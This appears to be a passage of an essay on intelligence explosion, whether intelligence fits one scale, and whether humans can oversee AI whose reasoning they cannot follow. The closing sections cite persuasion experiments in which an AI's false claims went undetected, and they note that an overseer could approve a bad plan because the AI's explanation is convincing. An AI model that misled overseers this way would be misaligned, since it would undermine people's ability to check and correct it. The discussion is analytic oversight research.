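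AI systems already do some genetic work. Genewein and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs and has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to chip circuits. These discoveries make existing designs more efficient. To tell whether an AI has discovered a design with a higher limit, researchers would need to train the new and old designs at many sizes and compare their scaling curves, as they did for recurrent networks and transformers.

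How much a redesign can achieve may depend on what general intelligence is made of. The essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts two possibilities. If one compact method works for most real problems, improving it helps everywhere. If general intelligence is a collection of narrow methods, each improvement helps in only a few areas, and the gains shrink faster. The essay takes the brain as evidence for a collection, because damage to one area can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects. However, it also notes that in people born blind, the visual area takes on other jobs, such as reading braille, which suggests a more general method underneath. Its conclusions are tentative, and there may be ways to achieve general intelligence other than the brain's.

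AI might also run short of new concepts. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by one of their team, Alexander Lerchner, that systems trained on human writing can recombine human ideas but not form fundamentally new ones. They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. Researchers could run a version of this thought experiment by training a model on texts up to a certain year and checking whether it makes later discoveries. If the hypothesis is right, new concepts would have to come from observations and experiments, and the time these take in the physical world would limit the speed of self-improvement.

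Speed could also produce an explosion without any gain in intelligence, a distinction Hutter made in his 2012 paper "Can Intelligence Explode?". In one of its scenarios, as Genewein and colleagues retell it, digital minds live in a simulated world that runs on ever faster computers. The minds and their world speed up together, so the only change they might notice is that the physical world outside seems to slow down. People outside would see centuries of work arrive within days, without any mind exceeding Chollet's ceiling.

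### More than one line

Claims that intelligence will grow exponentially assume that it fits on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such scale is arbitrary. One could list every kind of task, give each a weight and calculate an overall score, but a different list and weights would be about as reasonable and could give a very different score.

For example, suppose a machine scores 90 at proving theorems and 30 at running a household, and a person scores 60 at both. The person's average is 60 however the tasks are weighted. The machine's average is also 60 with equal weights, but it rises to 72, above human level, if theorems count for 70%, and falls to 48, below human level, if they count for 30%.

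A single failure or success therefore proves little. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even very capable systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks, and do not think this would rule out outstanding general intelligence. A high score on an IQ test also would not show that a machine is capable at anything else. An AI could win a forecasting tournament and still be poor at predicting what a new policy would do.

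Their argument is weaker if one system becomes better than people at everything on the list, because it would then rank above them under any set of weights. This is roughly what Genewein and colleagues mean by superintelligence. An intelligence explosion also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. An AI that kept getting better at AI research alone could still transform the field, regardless of its ability at other tasks.

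### Steering what nobody can follow

Towell argues that people won't be able to steer an advanced AI, because human working memory is too limited. People can steer a system only if they understand where it is heading, which requires following its reasoning, and an advanced AI's reasoning will be too much for a person to hold in mind. He thinks better tools wouldn't solve the problem, because people would then have to trust the tools.

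But people often control things without understanding how they work. A hospital board can judge a surgeon by how many of her patients recover, and dismiss her if too few do, without understanding the operations. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. A computer might need hours to produce an exam timetable without clashes, but a secretary can check it by reading each pupil's list of exams.

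Mathematics is the best current example. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Lean's core program, which does the verifying, is small enough for specialists to study. This answers Towell's point about tools, because trust in the proof ultimately rests on a program that people understand. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, but doesn't have to follow the proof.

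A lot of advice can't be tested like this, which is Towell's main worry about general AI systems. A check also covers only what someone thought to include, so the exam timetable may have no clashes and still put a pupil's four hardest exams on the same day.

Anyone can score a forecaster's many election predictions once the votes are counted, even without understanding the reasoning behind them. A prediction of what would happen if a city cut police funding can't be scored this way, because the city either makes the cut or doesn't, and nobody observes the alternative. Advice on large decisions mostly depends on predictions of this second kind.

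The persuasion experiments give reason to doubt checks that depend on human judgement. Listeners were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when more of the partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. An overseer who relies on an AI's own explanation of its plan may therefore approve a bad plan because the explanation is convincing. Towell is right to worry about tasks that have no independent test, though he is too pessimistic about tasks that have one.

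The problem can arise even if machines are no more intelligent than people, because the AI in those experiments won by writing more and faster. Both views therefore imply that overseers will fall behind the volume of AI output. If the machine slowed down, the bounded-efficiency view implies that an expert with enough time should come to understand any decision, so inspecting a random sample would help, whereas the design view implies that some decisions would stay opaque however long the expert studied them. Researchers could test this by giving experts months to study a system's decisions and explanations, then asking them to predict where it will go wrong on new cases with known answers.
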